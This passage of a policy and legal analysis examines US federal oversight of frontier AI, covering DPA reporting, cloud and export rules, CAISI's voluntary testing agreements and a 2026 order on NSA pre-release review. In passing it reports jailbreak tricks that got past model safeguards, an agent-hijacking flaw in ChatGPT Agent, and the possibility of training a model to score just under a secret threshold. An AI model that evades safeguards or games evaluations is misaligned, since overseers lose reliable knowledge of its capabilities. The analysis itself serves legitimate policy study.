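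The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them wealthy technology firms. Zero was possible because the threshold for models was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use". The bureau put the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents and gave no cost in dollars. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Even at $200 an hour, the whole industry would have paid $1 million a year. The estimate may well be low, since lawyers would have checked every sentence about a dangerous test result, but even ten times that amount would not be expensive for companies of this size.

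In the proposal, the department also gave its fullest public defense of relying on the DPA. It argued that manufacturers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software were building AI models into their products. The government therefore needed to know how many companies could make the most capable models, whether those models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. This is a fairly ordinary argument about supply, and it answers much of the criticism that the reports had nothing to do with defense production.

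The legal argument is weaker for the biological tests. The department reasoned that the government had to prepare the defense industry for enemies who use AI to develop weapons, and that test results would show whether new investments were necessary. A judge might have found that reasoning weak. Oddly, when the department quoted the act's definition of national defense, it left out the sentence on protecting critical infrastructure, which would have given the cyber tests a much firmer basis.

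### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The department had already proposed another reporting rule that January, for companies that rent out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have had 15 days to file a report naming the customer and describing the training run. The report would not have included test results, since cloud companies do not normally have any.

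The proposal carried out both Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term, and parts of Biden's order, according to *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* by the law firm Akin Gump. Trump had asked for the identity checks, and Biden added the reports on training runs.

Both presidents relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law that Trump later used for tariffs. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden told Congress that he was taking further steps under a 2015 national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Export control law would have been an awkward alternative. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export, according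 to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The emergency law suited this proposal much better than it would suit a general testing rule, because a foreign customer supplies the foreign interest that the law requires. The law expressly allows the president to require reports about the transactions it covers, so the 2026 tariff ruling would probably not have weakened the proposal much. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than the penalties under section 705 of the DPA. A cloud company could have tried the law's exemption for "information or informational materials", which helped TikTok and its users block Trump's restrictions on the app in 2020. This defense looks weak, because a duty to report a transaction does not restrict speech very directly.

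There is no sign that the department finished either rule or formally withdrew it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still described the cloud proposal as unfinished in March 2025, two months after the revocation. Agencies do not have to withdraw proposals, and neither proposal imposed obligations on companies. On his first day in office, Trump also told agencies not to issue new rules until his appointees had reviewed them. A later administration could in theory take up the old drafts, but after so long it would need new public comments to defend a final rule in court.

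### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, which listed 78 orders and memoranda from the previous administration and gave no reason specific to AI. Revoking an order does not cancel what agencies have already done under it, so Trump needed a second order. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI, as far as the law allowed. Until they could do so, they had to grant every available exemption.

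| Measure | What happened after January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Ended at once** | |
| Instruction to require reports from developers | No official had to collect them any longer |
| Emergency powers for reports on foreign training runs | The Commerce Department lost the powers Biden had given it |
| White House AI Council | Lost its legal basis |
| **Needed separate action** | |
| Memoranda on federal agencies' own use and purchase of AI | The White House budget office replaced them on April 3, 2025 |
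| Screening rules for federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA | Trump ordered a revision or replacement in May 2025 |
| **Continued** | |
| Section 705 and the Commerce Department's authority to use it | Both remained, subject to the DPA's expiry dates |
| Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers | Remained in force |
| NIST's finished guidance on generative AI | Remained available for voluntary use |
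| US AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements with companies | Continued; the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 |

The revocation affected the two reporting duties differently. The Commerce Department lost the emergency powers behind the reports on foreign training runs, because Biden's order had delegated them. It kept its power under section 705, which it had held since 2012 under an order by President Obama that Trump left in place. On January 21, 2025, the Secretary of Commerce could still have demanded test results from every leading developer, and a developer that refused would have risked prosecution. But he was no longer under a presidential order to collect them, and Trump plainly did not want him to.

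The revocation did not entitle companies to have their answers to the 2024 survey back, and officials still had to keep those answers confidential.

One testing requirement, which applied to federal agencies, survived in revised form. In 2024 the White House budget office had told agencies to test AI systems before using them in ways that could affect people's rights or safety. The office's replacement memorandum of April 2025 dropped much of the Biden-era policy but still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. That rule covers an agency's own use of a system, for example to decide who receives benefits, and does not require developers to test frontier models before releasing them.

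### The AI Diffusion Rule

Supporters of the reporting duty could reasonably wish that the Commerce Department had finished its rule in 2024, because a president cannot revoke a final rule just by signing an order. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, shows what might have happened if it had. The department published that rule on January 15, 2025, in the last week of Biden's term, under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 law it uses to license exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes controls on advanced chips and AI model weights, along with security requirements for storing the chips.

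The rule would have required companies to get a license before sending the weights of the most advanced models abroad, unless the developer had published them. It did not require anyone to test a model, and a developer could have served foreign customers from American servers without exporting the weights. But it was the first binding federal regulation to control the weights of frontier models.

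The department issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took legal effect immediately and the public could comment afterwards. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the department said in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and would replace it later. The web version of the release said the department had "announced" a rescission, while the attached document said it had "initiated" one.

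In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the department should have submitted the press release to Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to submit a new rule to Congress before it can take effect. The department replied in January 2026 that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

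GAO considered the two parts of the announcement separately in its May 12 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that the rescission was only planned, so there was nothing yet to submit to Congress. But the instruction not to enforce the rule was already complete, applied to everyone and relieved companies of real obligations, so it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted. The department had argued that it was only using its enforcement discretion, but GAO pointed out that the department itself had predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

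Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record six days later, but GAO cannot force a department to do anything, and the 1996 act leaves little room for lawsuits over whether an agency submitted a rule properly. Still, the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the rule was legally in effect and that companies had no valid exemption from it. The government normally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a later administration could in theory have pursued exports made while the rule was in force. A company could have answered that the department had said in writing that it would not enforce the rule, and a court would very likely have accepted that defense.

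The announcement also left companies unsure whether a 2023 license requirement for chips going to Chinese-owned firms abroad still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of the existing regulations. In May 2026 the department issued guidance saying that the requirement did still apply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

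The department had trouble producing a replacement. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) says the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. The administration had condemned the earlier rule as too burdensome, so a global permit requirement would have been a strange replacement.

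The department formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, more than 18 months after the press release. It did so in another interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the department never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the department removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the category that controlled model weights. The department kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of a provision on chips made abroad with American technology.

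The new rule also addresses the problem behind the January 2024 cloud proposal, this time through export law. It requires licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

### Would a reporting rule have lasted?

If the Commerce Department had completed its reporting rule in December 2024, the revocation of Biden's order would not have repealed it, because the rule would still have rested on the DPA and Obama's 2012 order. The DPA exempts most actions under it from the usual rulemaking procedures, but the department must still publish a regulation and allow at least 30 days for comments. To repeal the rule properly, the new administration would have needed another comment period and good reasons, which would not have been hard to find. The department could have said that it preferred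 voluntary cooperation and that a rule covering at most 15 companies provided little information it could not get by asking.

The Diffusion Rule is an imperfect guide to how long repealing a reporting rule would have taken. Export control rules are easier to remove than most because ECRA lets the Commerce Department change them without prior notice and comment, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) notes. The department could have rescinded the Diffusion Rule in a single document in May 2025, and the delay seems to have come from disagreement about the replacement. A reporting rule would have been legally harder to repeal but politically easier, since it would not have needed a replacement.

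Congress could have canceled a finished rule faster than the department could. Under the Congressional Review Act, simple majorities in both houses can cancel a recent rule, without a Senate filibuster, if the president agrees. Any version of the reporting rule finished after the September proposal would have been recent enough for the Congress that met in January 2025 to cancel. Republicans controlled both houses and used the act that year against more than a dozen Biden-era rules. Cancellation would have left supporters of reporting worse off than if the rule had never been finished, because the act forbids an agency to reissue a canceled rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. A later president who wanted regular reports under the DPA might then have had to ask Congress to authorize them.

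But the administration would hardly have needed a repeal. Under the proposed procedure, a company had to disclose its test results only in answer to questions from the bureau. If officials had stopped sending questions, companies would have had to send only a short email each quarter. The White House budget office could also have ended the duty in practice. Its approvals of federal information requests expire after at most three years, and no one can be penalized for ignoring a request that lacks a valid control number from the office.

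An open announcement of non-enforcement would probably have drawn the same objection from GAO as the press release on the Diffusion Rule. GAO had already found in January 2026 that the federal regulator of credit unions made a rule when it announced that certain credit unions no longer had to report their overdraft fee income. That reporting duty is quite close to the one for AI, but a GAO finding would again have been only an opinion. The courts would have been little help either. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court left a possible exception for an agency that adopts a general policy of abandoning its duties, but someone with standing would still have had to sue. Developers would have welcomed the end of the reporting duty, and an outside researcher worried about dangerous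 models would have struggled to show a concrete injury because the reports were confidential.

A final rule would still have had some value while in force. Until November 2026, a new Secretary of Commerce could have started enforcing the Diffusion Rule by reversing the press release, without writing a new rule. Some cautious companies might also have kept sending reports in case a later administration asked for them. But to keep test results coming under an administration that did not want them, someone outside the executive branch would have needed the power to enforce the duty, and section 705 gives no one else that power.

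## Voluntary testing agreements with the Commerce Department

Government scientists kept testing frontier models after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to such tests five months earlier. Both companies had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit that the Biden administration set up inside NIST shortly after the order. The order had not created the institute, so revoking the order did not abolish the institute or cancel its agreements.

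### Early access for government testers

NIST announced on August 29, 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, that each company had signed a memorandum of understanding, a document recording what two parties intend to do. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the company would jointly study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart.

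NIST did not say which models counted as major, how long before release the testers would get them, or what would happen if a developer launched a model before the testers finished. A developer could apparently give the testers a model a few days before launch and still comply with the announced terms.

Unlike Biden's reporting duty, the agreements let government staff run their own tests, but only with the company's permission.

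### A new name and a different mission

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center stayed in NIST and kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers.

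Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He also asked it to examine foreign models for backdoors and to resist burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments. He did not mention testing whether models deceive their users or evade human control, although his wording allowed such tests. He could set these priorities without legislation or public comment because no statute defined the center's mission.

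The center changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump signed an order on September 29 making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The center had done most of its known testing as CAISI.

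### Three more developers in May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes government evaluations before a model's release, further assessment after it and joint research. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do rather than how reliably it refuses. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST expected the results to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

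NIST added that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Neither NIST announcement lists Meta or Amazon, and CAISI cannot make them join.

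The announcement disappeared within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that on May 11 the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House offered an immediate explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* notes that the deletion did not necessarily mean officials had canceled the program.

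The administration was then divided over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models, as Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. That is a plausible reason for taking the page down, but only a guess.

The deletion had no legal effect on the agreements, which are between CAISI and the companies and don't depend on publication. But it does show how little the public can rely on a voluntary agreement. The Commerce Department could remove its account of the testing agreements without notice, whereas it had to publish a formal rescission to remove the AI Diffusion Rule from the Code of Federal Regulations.

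### What the agreements rest on

NIST named no statute in either announcement, and it needed little statutory authority to sign the agreements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding. An agency can sign a nonbinding memorandum as long as the work it describes falls within the agency's powers, and testing AI models is well within NIST's. The act that governs NIST dates from 1901 and lets the Secretary of Commerce make contracts and cooperative research arrangements through NIST's director. Congress added voluntary standards for trustworthy AI to NIST's work in 2020. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, it allowed NIST to set up testbeds for studying how AI systems fail or come under attack.

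NIST could also have used a cooperative research and development agreement, a more formal contract that Congress authorized for federal laboratories in the 1980s. It lets a laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, to joint work with a company, and the law protects the company's confidential information. NIST used this form for the large consortium of companies and universities that it assembled around the institute in 2024. It called the May 2026 documents only "agreements", so their exact form is unclear.

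Neither announcement includes terms for leaving the agreement. If the memoranda are not binding, either side can stop cooperating at any time without owing the other anything. Even a formal research contract normally lets either party withdraw after written notice. A developer or a later Secretary of Commerce who wanted the testing to continue would probably lack the argument New York had in the dispute over congestion charges.

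Even after a company left its agreement, government testers could not freely publish what they had learned from an unreleased model. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority.

CAISI cannot compel a test because Congress has given NIST no power to regulate AI developers. NIST makes measurements, publishes guidance and helps industry write standards. Companies may ignore the guidance and standards unless another law or a contract makes them mandatory. NIST cannot demand a model, license a release or fine anyone. If CAISI's testers found that a new model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, they could tell the developer and warn other agencies, but the developer could still release the model. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would be of little help, since it covers information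 much more clearly than tests.

A company that is free to withdraw would lack standing to sue over the agreements. If officials punished it for withdrawing, it could challenge the punishment, and the outcome would depend on the law officials used to impose the punishment.

### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced, unreleased models. The total also includes tests done after release. NIST did not break it down by company or date, so outsiders cannot tell how many models CAISI tested early enough to influence a launch, or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

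The early published reports were fairly detailed. The American and British institutes issued joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model in the comparison. The American institute also tried publicly known tricks for getting around Claude's safeguards, and most of them worked. The institutes called the findings in both reports preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources, and they did not give either model a pass or a fail.

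CAISI's best-known report of 2025 needed no agreement because it covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download. CAISI found that one of them complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This finding is useful to a company choosing a model, but it doesn't show how well the voluntary agreements work. That officials published an unflattering report on a foreign competitor is also weak evidence of what they would do with one on an American company.

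In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Trump's new order on AI security, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the matter with two White House officials in a letter of June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The reports had not resumed by early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The agreements evidently do not require CAISI to publish anything, so the pause did not have to interrupt the testing.

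### Why both sides have continued

The agreements have already outlived the executive order that was in force when OpenAI and Anthropic signed them. Their survival in January 2025 is limited evidence that both sides benefit, because the agreements did not depend on the order, nobody had to do anything to keep them, and Trump's staff had more urgent things to cancel. Stronger evidence came in May 2026, when an administration that had dismissed its predecessor's approach to AI safety chose to renegotiate the old agreements and add three developers. Anthropic also kept its agreement during a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

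Both sides get something they would struggle to obtain otherwise. The government gets to see models before its adversaries do, often in versions without safeguards, and no statute clearly entitles it to that access. Companies get help from people with access to classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, which gives them a reason to take part even without a legal duty. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI model could have taken control of the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

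OpenAI has since urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News. This suggests that the company sees testing as more than a burden it tolerates for the sake of good relations. It may also hope that a respected voluntary system will make Congress less eager to pass a compulsory one, which would give it another reason to keep participating.

Work with outside firms has continued despite the turmoil at the center. In late October 2026 the data company Scale released DualChem, a set of tests meant to help government agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. It was the first such benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

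### What the testing depends on

Good relations with developers are of limited use if the center cannot pay or keep its testers. Federal Budget IQ reports that congressional negotiators set aside "up to" $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, with no guaranteed minimum, out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. According to ABC News, the British institute has roughly eight times as much.

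The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's total budget from about $1.18 billion, excluding projects that members of Congress had added for particular recipients, to $854 million. The administration evidently values the testing more than most of NIST's other work. But Congress has not yet approved the money, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft on November 12. The stopgap law that keeps NIST's funding at its 2026 level expires on December 11, the same day as the Defense Production Act. If Congress let funding lapse, much of CAISI's work would probably stop, even though every agreement would remain in place.

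The center has also struggled to keep a director. Elizabeth Kelly, who led it when OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, then dropped him within days and chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The only reason quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) is a decision to go in a different direction. Fall resigned after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The center still had no permanent head in November.

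By then it was not entirely clear who ran the center. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been reporting informally to a White House office.

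Critics of the move fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. Both may be right. A House committee approved a bill in June that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a bill, a secretary or president can reorganize the center at will.

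On balance, the agreements have lasted because both sides benefit, but the officials in office decide their purpose. Since 2024, officials have changed which risks the center focuses on, who runs it and whether it publishes its results, without breaking any promise to a developer. A later commerce secretary could keep all five agreements and request almost no tests.

The companies' willingness to cooperate has not been seriously tested either, since there is no publicly known case in which CAISI objected to a release and a developer had to choose between its advice and a valuable launch. The move toward the White House could also make companies more careful about what they share. A developer may be willing to give a model without safeguards to scientists at a standards laboratory, but less willing if their findings go straight to officials deciding whether to restrict its products.

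## The June 2026 order on government review before release

While CAISI was testing models under its agreements with developers, Trump set up a second voluntary review by signing Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Federal Register (2026) published the order three days later. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, gives the review's central decision to an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). A developer can ask the NSA whether a model is skilled enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government early access, but the law requires neither step.

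### How the review window shrank

The order followed the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Trump had set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints. But by early May, his staff were preparing to act as gatekeepers for the most powerful new models, according to *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026). *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), a statement from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, cites a New York Times report that Trump might create a working group to oversee testing before release.

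Trump called off a signing planned for May and signed the order in June. It allows the government up to 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

Shortening the 90-day window mattered more commercially than legally. Like the shorter window, a 90-day one would not have bound anyone unless Trump had found a statute to support it. But a three-month wait could erase much of a developer's lead over a rival, so few developers would probably have volunteered. The shorter window leaves testers less time, and limited time was one reason the American and British institutes gave in 2024 for calling their findings preliminary.

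Officials discussed legal authority while drafting the order. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a government index of records that includes a draft dated May 24. According to the index, the draft contains a discussion of "authorities" with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises on whether executive orders are lawful. The government has not released the lawyers' advice. The order Trump signed nine days after the draft's date cites no statute for the review.

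### Designation by the NSA

Under Section 3, the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days, until August 1, to set up the review. The Commerce Department, which had led federal work on testing since 2023, was only one of the offices the three agencies had to consult.

Under section 3(a), these officials develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold above which a model counts as covered. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both.

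The order covers models based only on their skill at hacking. A model that is mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or deceived its users. Biden's reporting duty also covered biological weapons and self-copying. CAISI can still look for such dangers, but only if the developer lets it.

Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its own model scored. Because the benchmark is not published, a developer also has to ask whether a model is covered. There is a decent argument for this secrecy, since attackers could learn from a published benchmark which skills the NSA worries about most, and a developer could use it to train a model to score just below the threshold.

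The order does not prevent the NSA from designating a model that nobody submitted, such as one it can buy access to after release. The developer would still have no obligation to the government. The designation matters more in section 2, where Trump told CISA to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The administration evidently wanted early access partly to defend its own networks.

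### Access before release to partners

In section 3(b), Trump told the officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". These partners are organizations that get a powerful model early so they can find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have the same tool.

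The 30 days count back from a model's release to partners, so the government could have the model for considerably longer than 30 days before the public does. The order's wording does not fit a developer that releases straight to the public. News reports tend to simplify the timing. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for instance, describes previews for the government before models reach the public.

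Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials access to its model for one afternoon would comply with the order. Trump also does not specify what officials should do with their access, or what follows if they find something alarming.

Suppose a developer gives the government a covered model on September 1, planning to release it to partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1. On September 20, testers find that the model can take over a widely used type of industrial controller. They can warn the controller's manufacturer, perhaps through the clearinghouse for software flaws that section 2 also created, and they can ask the developer to wait. The developer may retrain the model, delay it, or give it to partners on October 1 as planned, because the order does not require the testers' approval.

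The developer and the government choose the partners together. Being chosen is valuable because a bank that can scan its systems a month early is safer than a competitor that cannot. Trump set no criteria for the choice and no way to settle disagreements. The developer presumably makes the final decision because it can withdraw, though one that hopes for federal contracts may not want to use that power. A bank that is not chosen would have little recourse, since the developer is a private company that can generally choose its customers.

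### What limits the order

Trump relied on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America", without naming a particular law. Elsewhere in the order he did mention specific statutes, including one that defines a national security system. In section 4 he told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecutions under three criminal laws, on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud, when someone uses AI to break into a computer. Those laws bind private people because Congress made the conduct a crime, but they do not cover testing a model or showing it to the government.

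Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That wording doesn't forbid officials from imposing such a requirement under another law, and section 5(a) expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have. The Commerce Department therefore kept its power to license exports, and it used that power against Anthropic in the same month.

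The disclaimer also does not mention testing or reporting duties. A government lawyer could argue that an order to run a test is not a license, a preclearance or a permit. This gap makes little practical difference because section 3 contains no power to impose a testing duty.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Biden's order had the same standard clause, which mostly affected critics who thought the duty too weak, but in this order it also affects developers that cooperate. Section 3(b) provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection, but a developer could not sue for breach of the order if an official leaked details of its unreleased model.

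The Trade Secrets Act does not let a developer sue over a leak, so the developer would need to rely on another law. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed companies to use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge an agency's decision to disclose information that the Trade Secrets Act protects. That helps a developer that learns of a planned disclosure in time, but it is little use after a leak. The framework may contain nondisclosure terms that work as a contract, but the administration has not published it.

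### A framework the public cannot read

The officials met their deadline. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, CBS News reported. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, adds that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

The next day, officials presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to the arrangement. Nolan (2026) gives the fullest account of its contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, drawing on news reports and people familiar with the process.

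On that account, the framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it for up to 30 days. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Nolan also quotes a report that "employees would be limited from accessing models", and takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would temporarily restrict a company's internal use of its newest model. Most proposals for regulating AI have not addressed internal use.

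These reported terms differ from section 3(a) of the order, which depends on cyber skills alone and doesn't distinguish between closed and open models. If Nolan's account is right, officials have added a broader test of national security risk but left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. That omission is odd from a security point of view, since a developer can't recall published weights. It would also exclude the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though their developers would have been unlikely to volunteer.

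On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued in early September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the suit as an attempt to enforce the request. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's complaint about a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

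The government produced 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages disclosed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms for joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners, and records on the program's legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with the group that month. On October 30 they withheld all 30 records they had found, which totaled 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny, one is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

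The government claims three exemptions for that document, which cover properly classified information, information that another statute protects, and internal deliberations. The claim about deliberations looks the weakest. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption protects the discussion before a decision but not the agency's final policy. An official had announced that the framework was final. If officials also gave the text to companies with their own interests in it, they would struggle to call it an internal document. The other two claims are much harder to defeat, because judges usually defer to the government on what would harm national security. A judge can read the pages privately and order the release of any part that is not exempt.

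There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since.

### Notice, equal treatment and the courts

Secrecy does limited harm to a developer's rights while the framework is truly voluntary, because no one can punish the developer for breaking terms it has never seen. Secrecy would become a problem if officials attached consequences to those terms. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish general policies that affect the public, and bars them from using an unpublished policy against a person who did not actually know of it. The government would argue that the duty to publish does not cover classified policies.

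A developer could then challenge a fine on constitutional grounds. In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a fine because the company could not have known how the agency interpreted its own rule. A company that had never seen the framework would have an even stronger case.

Unequal treatment is a more immediate problem. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Companies that work with open weights don't know whether they may submit a model, and some fear that customers will prefer rivals whose models appear "government-approved". Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors the large firms that have read the rules. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that more than two dozen organizations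 from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the rules.

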